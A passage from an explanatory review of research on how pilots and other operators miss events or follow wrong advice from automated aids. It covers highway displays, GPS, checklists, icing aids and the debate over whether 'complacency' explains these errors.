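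The same problem affects the other comparisons to some degree. Many of them compare results from different studies, so if researchers who tested highways happened to stage events that were harder to see, pooling the results would make the highway look responsible for the extra misses. The significance tests also treat every event as independent, although some pilots faced more than one, so they overstate the statistical significance of the differences. Even so, the miss rate was twice as high with the highway, and chance or mismatched studies seem unlikely to account for a difference that large.

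The 32% figure probably overstates how often airline crews miss unexpected events, because many of the studies tested a single pilot in a light aircraft. If two pilots missed events independently at that rate, both would miss about one event in ten. Crew members don't fail independently, as the three men on the flight deck of Flight 401 showed, so the true rate for crews is probably between those two figures. The rate also applies only when something unexpected happens, and most flights have no such event.

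A third paper from the same group reverses one of the results. Hooey and colleagues found that pilots missed fewer events outside the window (29%) than inside the cockpit (39%). *Predicting Pilot Performance in Off-Nominal Conditions* (Wickens, Hooey and colleagues, 2009) reports that pilots missed 55% outside and only 19% on the instrument panel. But its closing summary contradicts these figures and agrees with the other two papers, describing an advantage for detecting rare events in the forward view. The most likely explanation seems to be a mistake in the figures, but the effect of location is best left open until someone resolves the discrepancy. The papers agree on the direction of the highway effect but differ slightly on its size. For truly surprising events outside, two give 55% against 33%, and the third gives 55% against 26%.

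### A model of where pilots look

The researchers pooled these studies mainly to test a computer model that predicts what pilots will fail to notice. It is based on four things that guide a person's eyes around a scene. *Salience* (*S*) is how much a place stands out. *Effort* (*F*) is how far the eyes have to move to reach it. *Expectancy* (*X*) is how often something changes there. *Value* (*V*) is how important the task is that the place serves, multiplied by how relevant the information there is to that task. In its simplest form, the pull of a place on the eyes is

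*S* − *F* + *X* + *V*,

and each term can have its own weight. A simulated eye moves around a drawing of the cockpit twice a second, and looks most often at the places with the strongest pull.

The model then puts an event somewhere in the scene and counts it as missed if the eye doesn't land there within 7.5 seconds. The predicted miss rate is the share of misses over a thousand runs. To represent a highway display, Wickens and colleagues gave the main flight instrument the highest possible scores for expectancy and value. For flight without the highway, they lowered both scores and raised the value of the outside view. The highway causes misses in the model because it is always changing and always useful, which leaves the eyes less time for the window.

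The model's predictions were within 14 percentage points of the observed rates in the pooled data for all six conditions, and within 7 points for four of them. The conditions were surprising events outside with and without the highway, events outside and inside the cockpit, and complete and milder surprises. The correlation between predicted and observed rates was 0.73.

That correlation is respectable for such varied studies, but it is a weaker test of the model than it sounds. With only six points, a correlation of that size would occur by chance about one time in ten. The researchers had also chosen conditions in which the pooled data showed strong effects. They admit that their only firm basis for the 7.5-second limit was that it fitted an earlier experiment well and gave the best correlation with the pooled data, so they partly fitted the model to the results it was supposed to predict.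 The model also underestimated how much worse pilots are at noticing a complete surprise than a mild one.

The model is more convincing about how pilots look around a cockpit in ordinary flight. In three earlier experiments in light aircraft simulators, it accounted for more than 90% of the variation in how long pilots looked at different areas, and for 75% in a Boeing 747 simulator. It is less useful for head-up displays, which were not among the six conditions. A pilot using one may look straight at the runway and still not notice what is on it, which a model based on where pilots look can't easily explain.

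### When the highway helped

In Iani and Wickens's experiment, pilots with a highway display were better at noticing a change in the weather than pilots without one, though they should have been worse if the display simply captured attention. On the third approach, a storm on the weather map changed direction about 45 seconds before the pilot had to choose between a short path to the runway and a longer detour. Afterwards, 12 of the 20 pilots with the highway reported noticing the change, compared with 4 of the 20 without it.

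In both groups, more pilots noticed the change when air traffic control radioed about the storm. Without the call, 4 of 10 pilots with the highway noticed it, and none of the 10 without the highway did. With the call, the figures were 8 and 4, excluding anyone who noticed only after hearing it. When the storm was a real threat, the pilots with the highway also flew less accurately for a few seconds, which is the opposite of what we would expect if they couldn't look away from the display.

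Iani and Wickens explain this by workload. Following a highway leaves pilots attention for other things, whereas turning written headings and altitudes into a flight path leaves them little to spare. Iani and Wickens suggest two reasons why their result differed from the earlier ones. Watching the weather was part of the pilots' job, even if they didn't expect the change, and the weather map was in a corner of the same screen as the highway. In the studies where the highway did harm, the event was often a complete surprise and was visible only through the window. Their experiment doesn't show which reason matters more.

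The highway gave pilots a clear advantage in noticing, but not in deciding what to do next. Of the pilots with the highway, 55% stayed on the short path, compared with 65% of those without it, a difference well within chance for groups of 20. Some of those who stayed were right to, because for half the pilots the storm was never going to cross the path.

### GPS units and the pilot's sense of position

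Pilots have to look down to program a GPS unit as well as to read it. SKYbrary's *Using GNSS as a VFR Navigation Tool*, a guide for pilots who navigate by sight, notes that a change of route may require considerable time "heads in cockpit". The Capstone pilots also reported spending considerable time heads-down on their first flights with the equipment, when many were still learning what the buttons did. On average, only 40% of questionnaire respondents had received formal training on any given function of the GPS unit.

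In *The Effects of a Scenario Based GPS Training Program on Pilot Proficiency*, Dornan, Bertrand and Craig (2005) used a simulator to observe pilots who had all qualified to fly on instruments within the past year, in aircraft with GPS. Many became so preoccupied with the GPS unit that they lost track of where they were, and some went dangerously off course. Others flew through their assigned altitude or turned past their assigned heading. The researchers report that computer-based training reduced both the mistakes and the time pilots spent looking at the GPS, but in their table of gaze times, the trained pilots looked at it far more than the untrained ones. Either the text or the table must be wrong, so the effect of training on gaze is uncertain. The evidence of preoccupation doesn't depend on that table, although the researchers describe the preoccupation more than they measure it.

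The Capstone pilots' most worrying stories were about the traffic display, which showed only aircraft that had the same equipment. Thirteen of the 41 pilots raised this as a problem, and said that pilots come to rely on the display and forget to look outside. Several reported near misses with aircraft that the display could not show. One had a Boeing 727 pass within 60 to 80 feet. The pilots assumed that no aircraft were nearby when the screen was empty, which is more like the mammogram readers' mistake of treating an unmarked film as clear than like tunnelling.

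Steve Casner, a NASA researcher, tested whether a moving map makes pilots more aware of where they are, as pilots generally assume. In the first of two experiments in Casner (2007), *The Effects of GPS and Moving Map Displays on Pilot Navigational Awareness*, pilots who flew a cross-country route with GPS and a moving map were much less aware of where they were than they thought. Casner describes this as an "out-of-the-loop" effect, in which people lose track of a task because a machine is doing it for them.

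In the second experiment, different pilots flew the same task but took a more active part in the navigation by picking out geographical features along the way. Their awareness was significantly better, though some of the improvement may reflect differences between the two groups of pilots. If the more active role did help, the map alone did not cause the first group's lower awareness, because the second group had it too. The first group probably didn't work out where they were because they could always check the map. Picking out landmarks isn't possible in cloud, and busy pilots have no time for it. In later work on airline pilots' manual skills, Casner again found that staying engaged seemed to matter more for the thinking parts of flying than for handling the controls.

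### Accidents in light aircraft

Simulator studies can't show whether these effects lead to more accidents or fewer. The NTSB's 2010 study *Introduction of Glass Cockpit Avionics into Light Aircraft* compared light aircraft that had electronic screens, or "glass cockpits", with similar aircraft that had conventional dials. The glass-cockpit aircraft had a lower overall accident rate but a higher fatal accident rate.

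The comparison does not show that staring at screens caused the fatal accidents, because the two groups of aircraft did different kinds of flying. The glass-cockpit aircraft made more long trips and flew more on instruments, while the older type made more short training flights, where accidents are common but less often fatal. The comparison also reflects everything that came with a glass cockpit, not just its effect on attention.

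Better displays may also lead pilots to attempt more dangerous flights. Of the 41 pilots whom Williams and colleagues interviewed, 34 thought the Capstone equipment made, or would make, pilots more likely to fly in poor visibility. More than half thought the same about flying through mountain passes in doubtful weather. These are opinions rather than flight records, but if they are right, a display could make each flight in bad weather safer and still leave the number of accidents unchanged, because pilots would make more of these flights.

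### Distraction or reduced monitoring?

A pilot might miss a truck on the runway because the display takes up all of their attention (tunnelling), or because they trust the display and have stopped checking (complacency). Hooey and colleagues thought both had contributed to their results, but a miss rate doesn't show which one caused a miss.

Distraction is the better explanation for the highway display's effect. The pilots were flying by the display, so they were hardly leaving the job to it, and the events they missed were where they couldn't see while looking at it. The case for distraction is weaker for head-up displays, because the effect is smaller and the pooled data on complete surprises are unclear. Reduced monitoring better explains the GPS map's effect. Casner's first group could have looked out of the window and identified a town or a river, and the second group did so when they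 had a reason to.

One experiment at NASA's Langley Research Center comes close to separating the two. In *Repeated Induction of Inattentional Blindness in a Simulated Aviation Environment*, Kennedy, Stephens and colleagues had 60 non-pilots complete a simple simulated landing. Twenty only monitored the automation, 20 steered while the automation controlled the speed, and 20 controlled both by hand. About ten seconds before touchdown, a truck drove onto the runway. Seventeen of the monitoring group failed to see it, as did 10 of the steering group and 15 of the fully manual group.

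The monitors and the hand-flyers missed the truck about equally often, but apparently for different reasons. The researchers then asked everyone whether they had seen anything on the runway, which alerted them to possible obstacles, and had them land again. This time a small plane crossed above the runway. Among the monitors, 17 had missed the truck but only 9 missed the plane, while among the hand-flyers the number fell only from 15 to 14. Kennedy and colleagues infer that the monitors had unused attention to spare, whereas the hand-flyers had none left to redirect.

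The groups were small, and the plane may have been easier or harder to see than the truck. Trained pilots may also have more attention to spare than novices who are struggling to land. In the pooled simulator studies, pilots missed half of the first surprises outside the window but only 23% of later ones. Part of that drop is because highway displays were more common in the studies of first surprises, but it suggests that even a pilot who is busy flying can often spare the attention to look outside after being surprised once.

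## Pilots who followed wrong advice, 1992–2014

A highway display can lead a pilot to miss a truck on the runway even when everything on the display is correct. In the 1990s, psychologists working with NASA's Ames Research Center studied what pilots do when an aid is wrong and the instruments in front of them show the error.

### The wrong engine

When something breaks on an airliner, the crew work through a checklist. By the early 1990s engineers were moving these lists from paper to screens, and the more automated versions sensed the state of the aircraft, so the crew no longer had to look it up. Mosier, Palmer and Degani (1992), in *Electronic Checklists*, compared two kinds of electronic checklist with a paper one in a simulated engine emergency. The crew had to work out which of two engines was more badly damaged and shut it down, but the automated equipment and the ordinary engine instruments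 pointed to different engines.

Of the crews with the auto-sensing checklist, 75% shut down the wrong engine, compared with 25% of those with a paper one. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000) reported these percentages, and people still cite them, most recently in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026). They are less reliable than their continued citation suggests, because full-simulator studies usually involve few crews. With four crews in each group, for example, the percentages would mean that three crews with the auto-sensing checklist and one with paper shut down the wrong engine, and chance alone would produce a gap that large about half the time.

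The researchers also compared crews who carried out the steps from memory with crews who read them from the list, and concluded that working from memory discouraged information gathering too. So the problem may not be limited to computers, since a drilled routine also lets a crew go from the first sign of trouble to the shutdown without checking much in between.

Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994), in *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, studied a task that lacks the fairly clear answer an engine gauge gives. They asked 30 airline pilots to reroute flights around bad weather with one of three versions of a planning aid. In the simplest, the pilot sketched routes and the computer worked out the consequences, such as fuel use. In the next, the pilot could also set limits and ask for the best route within them. In the most automated, the computer proposed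 a route without being asked.

Some of the software's proposed routes were poor, partly because it took no account of uncertainty in the weather forecast. Pilots who were given a route explored fewer alternatives and were more likely to accept a poor route than pilots who had to sketch their own, even though both groups could see the weather equally well. The proposal seems to have changed where they started thinking, and many of them didn't move far from that starting point.

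### A fire warning without a fire

The most famous result in this field comes from a false engine fire in a 1998 experiment by Mosier and colleagues. Twenty-five airline pilots, all used to highly automated cockpits, flew simulated trips from Los Angeles to San Francisco with displays much like those of a Boeing 747-400. At one point the alerting system announced an engine fire. The experimenters had reminded the pilots during preparation that a real fire would show up on five other indicators, but none of the five showed one.

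Virtually every pilot shut the engine down. Aviation Today reports that on a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots answered that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running. They knew the right policy but had not followed it, and they did not defend the shutdown as caution, although ignoring a real fire is much worse than losing the thrust of a healthy engine.

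About two thirds of them also remembered at least one other sign of fire, although there had been none. The pilots may have misread an instrument at the time because they expected a fire, or they may have filled in the memory later, when asked to explain the shutdown. Either way, a pilot's sincere "I checked" is weak evidence that the pilot did. This is a problem for incident reporting systems like the one for which Billings defined complacency, because they consist of such statements.

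The automation also failed silently during these flights, for instance by not carrying out an instruction the pilot had entered. The pilots missed about half of these failures. Nobody flew the same trips without the automation, so there is no unaided rate to compare this with.

### Forty-one per cent and sixty-five per cent

The student experiment supplied the missing baseline, a comparison group without an aid. The journal version, *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999), and Skitka's report to NASA describe the same 80 students, half of whom had an aid. Each student flew eight short trials containing 100 events in all, such as a gauge moving into its red zone or the aircraft passing a marker on the map. The aid was right about 88 events, gave no alert for six and gave a wrong instruction for the other six.

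The aided students missed 41% of the events for which they got no alert, while the unaided students missed 3% of the same events. Thackray and Touchstone had found almost no such difference, but their students had one main task, whereas Skitka's also had to track a moving target with a joystick throughout.

The aid gave six wrong instructions, and the students using it followed them 65% of the time. Only one student followed none, and nearly a quarter followed all six, although they knew that the gauges and map were always right.

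Aviation Today gave its readers these error rates but left out that the aided students did better overall.

| Events | Number | Correct with the aid | Correct without the aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aid right | 88 | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Aid gave no alert | 6 | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| Aid gave a wrong instruction | 6 | 2.1 | 6.0 |
| All | 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

(The 6.0 is not in the report but follows from the other figures in its column.)

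From these results we can calculate how often the aid would have to fail before the students were better off without it. When it was right, it raised their accuracy by 12.7 percentage points (*g*). When it failed in either way, it lowered their accuracy by 51.6 points (*l*). The benefit and harm cancel when the share of failures equals *g*/(*g* + *l*), which here is 12.7/64.3, or about 20%. The actual aid failed in 12% of events, so it raised accuracy overall, but one that failed in 25% would have lowered it if students had relied on it to the same degree.

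The 20% probably slightly overstates the loss from using the aid, because Skitka scored the six events with no alert more leniently than the ordinary ones. Any response to those six counted as correct, even the wrong button, because the aim was to find out whether the student had noticed the event. This probably helps explain why unaided students scored 97% on those events but only 82% on the ordinary ones.

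### Why people follow a wrong aid

Skitka and Mosier's group proposed three causes. People save effort, and following an instruction is easier than reading the gauges. They credit the machine with authority, as if it were an expert who knows more than they do. And they share responsibility with it, much as people in a group tend to work less hard than people on their own. (Aviation Today lists four causes because it counts this slacking off separately from the feeling of being less responsible.)

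The best direct evidence for shared responsibility comes from the questionnaire the students filled in after the task. Those who agreed that the aid let them off-load responsibility made more commission errors (correlation 0.66) and more omission errors (0.44). These correlations are unusually strong for questionnaire items in this field. But because the students answered afterwards, some who had followed the aid may have been describing what they did rather than why they did it.

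Students who believed that the aid made them more accurate made more errors, and those who gave higher estimates of how often it was wrong made fewer commission errors. Both findings fit the idea of authority. Skitka interprets the second correlation the opposite way, as though trusting the aid protected people, but the students were estimating how often it failed, and the correlation is negative. Blind faith can't fully explain the errors, though, because students thought on average that the aid gave correct instructions about 82% of the time, when the true figure was 94%, and they still followed most of the wrong ones.

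A later study in the same report tested authority more directly. Skitka asked 70 students to imagine being a pilot with a damaged engine, in a scenario modelled on the 1992 checklist study. The computer advised shutting down one engine, but the gauges implied that the other should be shut down. Each student made 18 choices, which varied in the stated reliability of the computer and the gauges and in whether an airport was close by or far away. Overall, the students had no preference for the computer. They mostly followed whichever source was more reliable, and split about evenly when the two were equally reliable.

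If computers carried special authority, the students should have favoured the computer in those ties. Some consistently did, but about as many favoured the gauges. But this was a pencil-and-paper exercise, so no student had to find the gauge reading, remember how reliable it was, or decide while steering. It therefore tests people's beliefs about computers fairly but is a poor test of their behaviour in a cockpit. Skitka took the result to mean that people who follow wrong advice mostly haven't looked at the other evidence.

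Aviation Today raises self-doubt as another possible explanation. When a warning appears, a pilot who has not been following events closely may assume that he has missed something the computer has caught. This resembles deferring to the computer as an authority, but it comes from the pilot's doubt about his own grasp of the situation.

### What made people follow it less

If people share responsibility with the machine, making them accountable should reduce their errors. In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that students made fewer errors when told they would be accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. *Check the box!*, a later paper on AI in hiring, cites this as one of the few successful remedies.

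In the false-fire experiment, Mosier and colleagues made some of the pilots accountable for their performance, but this had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable, whichever group they were in, did double-check the automation more and make fewer errors. Perhaps airline pilots already feel about as accountable as an experimenter can make them feel. Or perhaps conscientious pilots both feel accountable and check their instruments, in which case feeling accountable doesn't itself lead to more checking or fewer errors.

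Airliners have two pilots partly so that one can catch the other's mistakes. Skitka tested whether a second person reduces errors, using 144 students, 48 working alone and 96 in pairs. The second student in each pair shared responsibility for monitoring and also had a sheet of multiplication problems, which stood in for a co-pilot's other duties. The pairs missed as many events and followed as many wrong instructions as the students working alone.

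The students had just met and one of them was doing arithmetic, so they differed from an airline crew. A parallel NASA study with real pilots found that the errors persisted in crews of two, but it had no pilots flying alone for comparison. There is therefore good evidence that a second person does not eliminate the errors, but much weaker evidence on whether a trained second person reduces them.

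The student study also compared three sets of instructions. One group was told that they could check the aid's instructions against the gauges and map, and another was told that they must. The third group was also told that they must check, and got a briefing on automation bias that explained its two kinds of error and how to avoid them. Half of all the students saw the word "Verify" next to every instruction from the aid.

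The briefing had a significant effect, but the order to check did not on its own, and neither did the word on the screen. Briefed students followed an average of 2.59 of the six wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 for students told only that they could check and 3.31 for those ordered to check. The briefing made no difference to omission errors. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick report the same pattern in their published account of the study.

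Later summaries of this research often omit that the briefing reduced errors. The abstract of *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* states that automation bias "cannot be prevented by training or instructions". This is strictly true, since the briefed students still followed 43% of the wrong instructions, but students who weren't briefed followed 64%. A briefing that prevents a third of commission errors is worthwhile if the effect lasts. The study can't show whether it does, because the session came straight after the briefing.

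It makes some sense that a briefing would help with only one kind of error. A wrong instruction gives a briefed person something to doubt at a particular moment, but an event the aid misses does not. The only protection then is to keep watching all the gauges, which is the work the aid was supposed to take over.

### Ice on the wing or on the tail

In *Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty*, Sarter and Schroeder (2001) tested an aid for pilots who fly into icing conditions. Unlike the studies above, theirs compared flight safety when the aid was right, wrong and absent.

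Ice on an aircraft's wings or tail can cause a stall, in which air no longer flows smoothly over the surface and the surface loses much of its lift. The two kinds of stall require nearly opposite responses. The pilot lowers the nose and adds power for a wing stall, but raises the nose and retracts the flaps for a tail stall. The correct response to one can cause or worsen the other, and the pilot has little time to work out which it is. Most pilots also know much less about tail icing than wing icing.

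The aid was a "smart icing system", then under development at the University of Illinois. As Bragg, Basar and colleagues (2002) describe it, the system measures in real time how ice is changing the aircraft's performance and handling, in effect using the whole aircraft as the ice sensor. Sarter and Schroeder simulated two versions. A status display showed the pilot what the icing problem was, and a command display showed what to do about it.

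Twenty-seven pilots took part, nine with each version and nine with no aid, and each flew 20 simulated approaches. The researchers varied whether the aid was accurate, whether the type of icing was familiar, when the ice appeared, and whether the autopilot was on. Pilots stalled in 30.00% of the encounters without an aid, 18.08% with accurate information, and 88.89% with inaccurate information.

So wrong information did far more harm than right information did good. How often the aid can be wrong before pilots are better off without it follows from these three numbers. If *e* is the share of encounters in which the aid is wrong, pilots with the aid stall at an average rate of

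18.08(1 − *e*) + 88.89*e* per cent.

The aid reduces stalls only if the stall rate with it is below 30.00%, the rate without it. This requires 70.81*e* < 11.92, or *e* < 0.168, so its error rate must be below about 17% of encounters. An aid that was wrong in 5% of encounters would lower the stall rate to 21.6%, and one that was wrong in 25% would raise it to 35.8%.

The break-even point is sensitive to the three stall rates, which come from small groups. If the nine unaided pilots had stalled in 25% of their encounters instead of 30%, the break-even point would be about 10%. If they had stalled in 35%, it would be about 24%. Either could easily have happened in a group that small.

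The calculation also assumes that pilots would rely on the aid equally however often it was wrong, because it uses the stall rates from this one experiment for every value of *e*. If the aid were wrong every other time, pilots would probably stop using it, and their stall rate would move back towards 30% instead of rising to the 53% that the formula gives. If it were wrong only once a year, an error could be even more dangerous than it was in the simulator.

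The break-even point moves only if pilots get better or worse at telling good advice from bad. If they came to ignore half of all advice, good and bad alike, the benefit and the harm would both halve, and the break-even point would stay at 17%. If checking the handling of the aircraft cut the stall rate under wrong advice from 89% to 60%, without reducing the benefit of correct advice, the aid could be wrong in 28% of encounters before it did net harm. Verification matters mainly because it can help pilots tell good advice from bad, whereas simply telling people to trust an aid less would achieve little.

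### Status, command and confidence

Both versions of the icing aid improved performance when they were accurate and made it worse than with no aid when they were not. The harm was particularly large with the command display and when the icing was unfamiliar. With a status display, a pilot who receives a wrong diagnosis still has to work out the response, and may notice while doing so that the diagnosis doesn't fit how the aircraft is behaving. A command display removes that step by giving the response directly. A pilot who has never encountered tail icing also has little knowledge with which to question either display.

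Sarter and Schroeder concluded that status displays may be the better choice in high-risk work unless designers can assume the aid is perfectly reliable, and they named medicine as an example. For a clinician, a status display might report "signs of fluid in the left lung" instead of "give a diuretic". But many medical aids fall between the two. "Probably malignant" describes the patient's condition, but it also nearly determines what the doctor does next.

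The word "Verify" appeared on the students' screen with every instruction, so it couldn't help them decide which ones to check. Another approach is to show the pilot the aid's confidence in each case. In *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids by Presenting Dynamic System Confidence Information*, McGuirl and Sarter (2006) had 30 instructor pilots each fly 28 approaches in a moving simulator with an icing aid based on a neural network. Half knew only the aid's overall reliability, and the other half also saw a continually updated display of its confidence.

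Pilots with the confidence display had significantly fewer stalls, were more likely to reverse their first response when it wasn't working, and estimated the aid's accuracy better. Reversing matters with icing because a pilot who treats the wrong surface can still recover by switching early enough. The experiment had no group without the aid, so it shows that displaying confidence made this aid safer, but not that using the aid was safer than having none. The benefit also depends on the displayed confidence being informative. An aid that is confidently wrong would presumably mislead pilots who see its confidence more than those who don't.

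### Is there a general threshold?

In *The Benefits of Imperfect Diagnostic Automation*, Wickens and Dixon (2007) pooled 20 studies to find how reliable automation must be to help people when it diagnoses a situation or alerts them to it. They plotted the automation's benefit, compared with having none, against its reliability. The benefit fell to zero at about 70% reliability, and below that people did better without the automation. Reliability also mattered more when people were busy, presumably because they relied on the automation more.

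The 70% figure is a useful warning about poor aids, but designers shouldn't treat it as a pass mark. By the formula above, benefit and harm cancel at 70% only if a wrong answer lowers accuracy about 2.3 times as much as a right answer raises it. The harm from a wrong answer was about four times the benefit of a right one in the student experiment, and nearly five times in the icing experiment. An icing aid that was right 75% of the time would clear the 70% threshold and still lead to more stalls than no aid. The threshold for each aid depends on how well people do without it and how easily they can recover from its mistakes.

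The pattern in Sarter and Schroeder's two displays also appears in a wider set of studies. In *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation*, Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues (2014) combined 18 experiments from various fields to find out what happens as automation takes over more of a task, from gathering and interpreting information to choosing and carrying out an action. With more automation, people performed better in routine operation, and their workload tended to fall, though this effect was less clear. When the automation failed, they performed worse and were less aware of what was going on.

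The harm was most likely to appear when automation moved from helping people interpret information to choosing the action for them. Status and command displays differ in roughly the same way, so Sarter and Schroeder's result seems less likely to be peculiar to icing. The meta-analysis is coarse because it placed very different tasks on a single scale and relied on whether each effect was statistically significant. It also implies a tradeoff for designers. If more automation improves routine performance, leaving out the recommendation loses some of that benefit on every ordinary flight but reduces the loss on the rare flight when the aid is wrong.

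## Is failing to check a bias or a sensible use of attention? The debate of 2000–2012

In the 1993 flight simulation, Parasuraman and colleagues inferred complacency from the failures people missed. Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki, who studied how people supervise machines, objected in *Attention and Complacency* (2000) that missed failures don't show complacency. Someone with several tasks can look at only one display at a time, and it makes sense to look least often at the one that seldom needs attention. Even a person who divides their attention perfectly will miss some failures that happen while they are looking elsewhere. Moray and Inagaki defined complacency as checking less than the best strategy requires, so demonstrating it means first working out what that strategy is.

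In the 1993 study, each gauge failure lasted ten seconds. Someone who glanced at the gauges every 30 seconds and noticed whatever was wrong would catch a third of the failures, the same share that the group with steady automation caught. We can't tell from that detection rate whether 30 seconds was too long to go between glances.

### When a check is worth its cost

Let *c* be the time and effort a check takes, *p* the chance that the aid is wrong, and *L* the loss if its error passes, with *c* and *L* measured on the same scale. If a check always reveals the error, it prevents an average loss of *pL*, so it is worth making when *p* is greater than *c*/*L*.

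Suppose, with invented numbers, that a technician uses software that diagnoses faults in a machine. Checking a diagnosis takes a minute, worth $3. The software is wrong once in 200 faults, and a wrong repair costs $400. A check saves $2 on average but costs $3, so the technician should trust the software without checking. But a study that planted errors in the software's advice would find that this technician followed the wrong advice every time.

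Now suppose the software recommends drug doses, with the same reliability and cost of checking, and one in 100 uncorrected errors kills a patient. If we value a life at $10 million, an uncorrected error costs $100,000 on average.

| What an uncorrected error leads to | Average loss | Average saving from a $3 check | Checking pays if the aid is wrong more often than |
|---|---|---|---|
| A wrong repair | $400 | $2 | 1 time in 133 |
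| A death in 1 case in 100 | $100,000 | $500 | 1 time in 33,000 |
| A death every time | $10 million | $50,000 | 1 time in 3.3 million |

When a life is at stake, checking is worthwhile even if the aid is almost never wrong, unless the check takes time from something equally serious. In the middle row, one check in 20,000 saves a life. If each check delays another patient by a minute, and more than one in 20,000 of those delays is fatal, checking causes more deaths than it prevents. This could be true in a crowded emergency department, but a doctor with nothing urgent to do still has good reason to check.

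Real checks also miss some errors. A check that catches only half of them is worth half as much, so the aid has to be wrong twice as often before checking is worthwhile. But the technician can't know that the software is wrong once in 200 faults unless someone checks, and without checks nobody will notice if an update makes it worse. Occasional checks can therefore be worthwhile even when each one seems to lose money.

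### How often people should have looked at the gauges

In *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* (2004), Bagheri and Jamieson tried to calculate the missing optimum. They had repeated the 1993 experiment with 24 people and an eye tracker, and again found that people detected the fewest failures when the automation was steady and highly reliable. Those people also looked at the gauges less than the others.

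To measure the value of each look, they had volunteers look at one task at fixed intervals, paced by a metronome, and measured how much the volunteers missed. They then calculated how to divide one look per second among the three tasks to minimize the total missed. The best strategy was to look at the gauges every 4.3 seconds, the tracking task every 1.5 seconds and the fuel tanks every 8.5 seconds. Someone who did this would see the gauges at least twice during any ten-second failure.

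People whose automation was consistently and highly reliable did significantly worse on the gauges than this strategy would have allowed, while people whose automation varied in reliability came close to it. This seems to show complacency by Moray and Inagaki's definition. Bagheri and Jamieson disagreed because people in every group tended to divide their attention better over time, whereas complacency should grow as people get used to a reliable machine. But that trend was not statistically significant, and people can check too little from the start.

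A bigger problem is that the model scores the share of failures a person misses, so missing two out of two counts the same as missing seven out of seven. This makes the best rate of looking almost the same for the reliable machine as for the unreliable one, whereas Moray and Inagaki argued that people should look at a reliable machine less often. If each missed failure carried a fixed penalty, the best rate for the reliable machine would be lower, and the people who watched it might have been closer to that rate than they appear in the model.

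### Does "complacency" explain anything?

Other critics thought a better benchmark would not fix the concept of complacency. In *Human factors and folk models* (2004), Sidney Dekker and Erik Hollnagel argue that complacency is a folk model, an everyday notion that passes for a scientific explanation. In their view, it replaces one label with another instead of breaking the problem into things researchers can measure. They also argue that no evidence could prove it false, and that people easily apply it to situations it was never meant to cover. They want researchers to describe what people do and infer less about their states of mind.

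A 2015 railway near miss near Doncaster, England, illustrates their concern, although no automation was involved. *Complacency*, an article by the aviation consultancy Aerossurance, describes how a track team walked back to work while trains were running. They had walked the same way earlier without incident and assumed it would be safe again. The team agreed that complacency was a factor, but the earlier walk already helps explain their decision, and calling it complacency adds almost nothing.

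Aerossurance quotes Moray and Inagaki as writing that to call behaviour complacent "is to blame the operator for failure to detect signals", when the fault may be in the system's design.

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens replied to the critics in *Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Trust in Automation* (2008). Situation awareness is a person's grasp of what is happening around them and what it means. They argued that many experiments support the three concepts in their title, and that researchers can measure them through behaviour, physical signs such as heart rate, and people's own ratings. These measures are separate from task performance, so predictions based on them can be tested and shown to be wrong.

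This answer works well where studies measured attention separately from missed failures, as Metzger and Parasuraman did by recording both where air traffic controllers looked and which conflicts they missed. It works less well for the 1993 experiment, which used missed failures as both the evidence of complacency and its supposed result. Still, "immune to falsification" seems too strong, because the researchers had predicted that steady reliability would lead to worse monitoring than varying reliability, and the experiment could have proved them wrong.

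Dekker was not persuaded, and his 2015 editorial, *The danger of losing situation awareness*, repeats the psychologist John Flach's complaint that such explanations are circular: a crew lost awareness because they were complacent, and we know they were complacent because they lost awareness. Dekker notes that NTSB investigators used both ideas to explain why an airliner took off from the wrong runway at Lexington, Kentucky, in an accident that killed 49 people. He also describes a criminal case in which prosecutors accused an operator of having "lost situation awareness", and imagines a lawyer using a journal article on the subject to trap a doctor in court.

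Dekker is right that an accident report can't establish complacency just by pointing to what the crew missed. But he goes too far when he writes that Moray and Inagaki had shown complacency to be "nonsense", because their demand for a benchmark implies that people could meet or fall short of it.

### The life-support experiments

Dietrich Manzey's group in Berlin designed a task that made it clear how much checking was needed. In *Misuse of automated decision aids* (2008), Bahner, Hüper and Manzey had people supervise a space capsule's simulated life-support system, which controlled conditions such as oxygen, pressure and temperature. When something broke, an aid raised an alarm and diagnosed the fault, and the participant had to order the right repair.

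The readings needed to check the diagnosis were hidden until the participant clicked on them. Each click displayed one reading for ten seconds, so the computer recorded everything a participant looked up. Each fault produced a known pattern of readings, so the researchers could list in advance which ones would confirm or rule out each diagnosis. They counted checking as incomplete if the participant ordered a repair without opening every reading listed for that diagnosis.

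Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) found in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* that 21% of participants followed the aid when it finally gave a wrong diagnosis. Those participants had generally not been checking properly. People who had never seen the aid fail in training checked less than those who had.

This benchmark answers only part of Moray and Inagaki's objection. It defines what a participant must look up to be sure of a diagnosis, but being sure may not be worth the time. In the first of the 2012 experiments, the aid was wrong about one fault in 19. Each repair took a minute, so ordering the wrong one added about a minute of manual control, and checking a diagnosis saved about three seconds on average. It would be hard to open and compare two to four readings in that time. If lost time were all that mattered, skipping the check would have been defensible.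 But the experimenters had explicitly warned participants to check every diagnosis, and in a real capsule much more than a minute would be at stake.

### Three versions of the aid

In that experiment, Manzey and colleagues divided 56 engineering students into four groups of 14. One group had no aid. Another had an aid that only diagnosed the fault, a third had one that also listed what to do, and the last had one that carried out the whole response once the student approved it. The students worked for five 40-minute blocks, and those with an aid used it in the middle three. The aid was right about the first 18 faults and wrong about the 19th.

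When the aid was right, students who had it diagnosed nearly every fault correctly, while students without it diagnosed 91% correctly. Students with the aid also found faults faster and reported a lower workload, and the most automated version brought the largest benefits. When the aid was wrong, 18 of the 42 students who had it followed it. Of the 14 students without an aid, 13 diagnosed the same fault correctly. A wrong diagnosis from the aid lowered accuracy about four times as much as a right one raised it, much as in Skitka's experiment.

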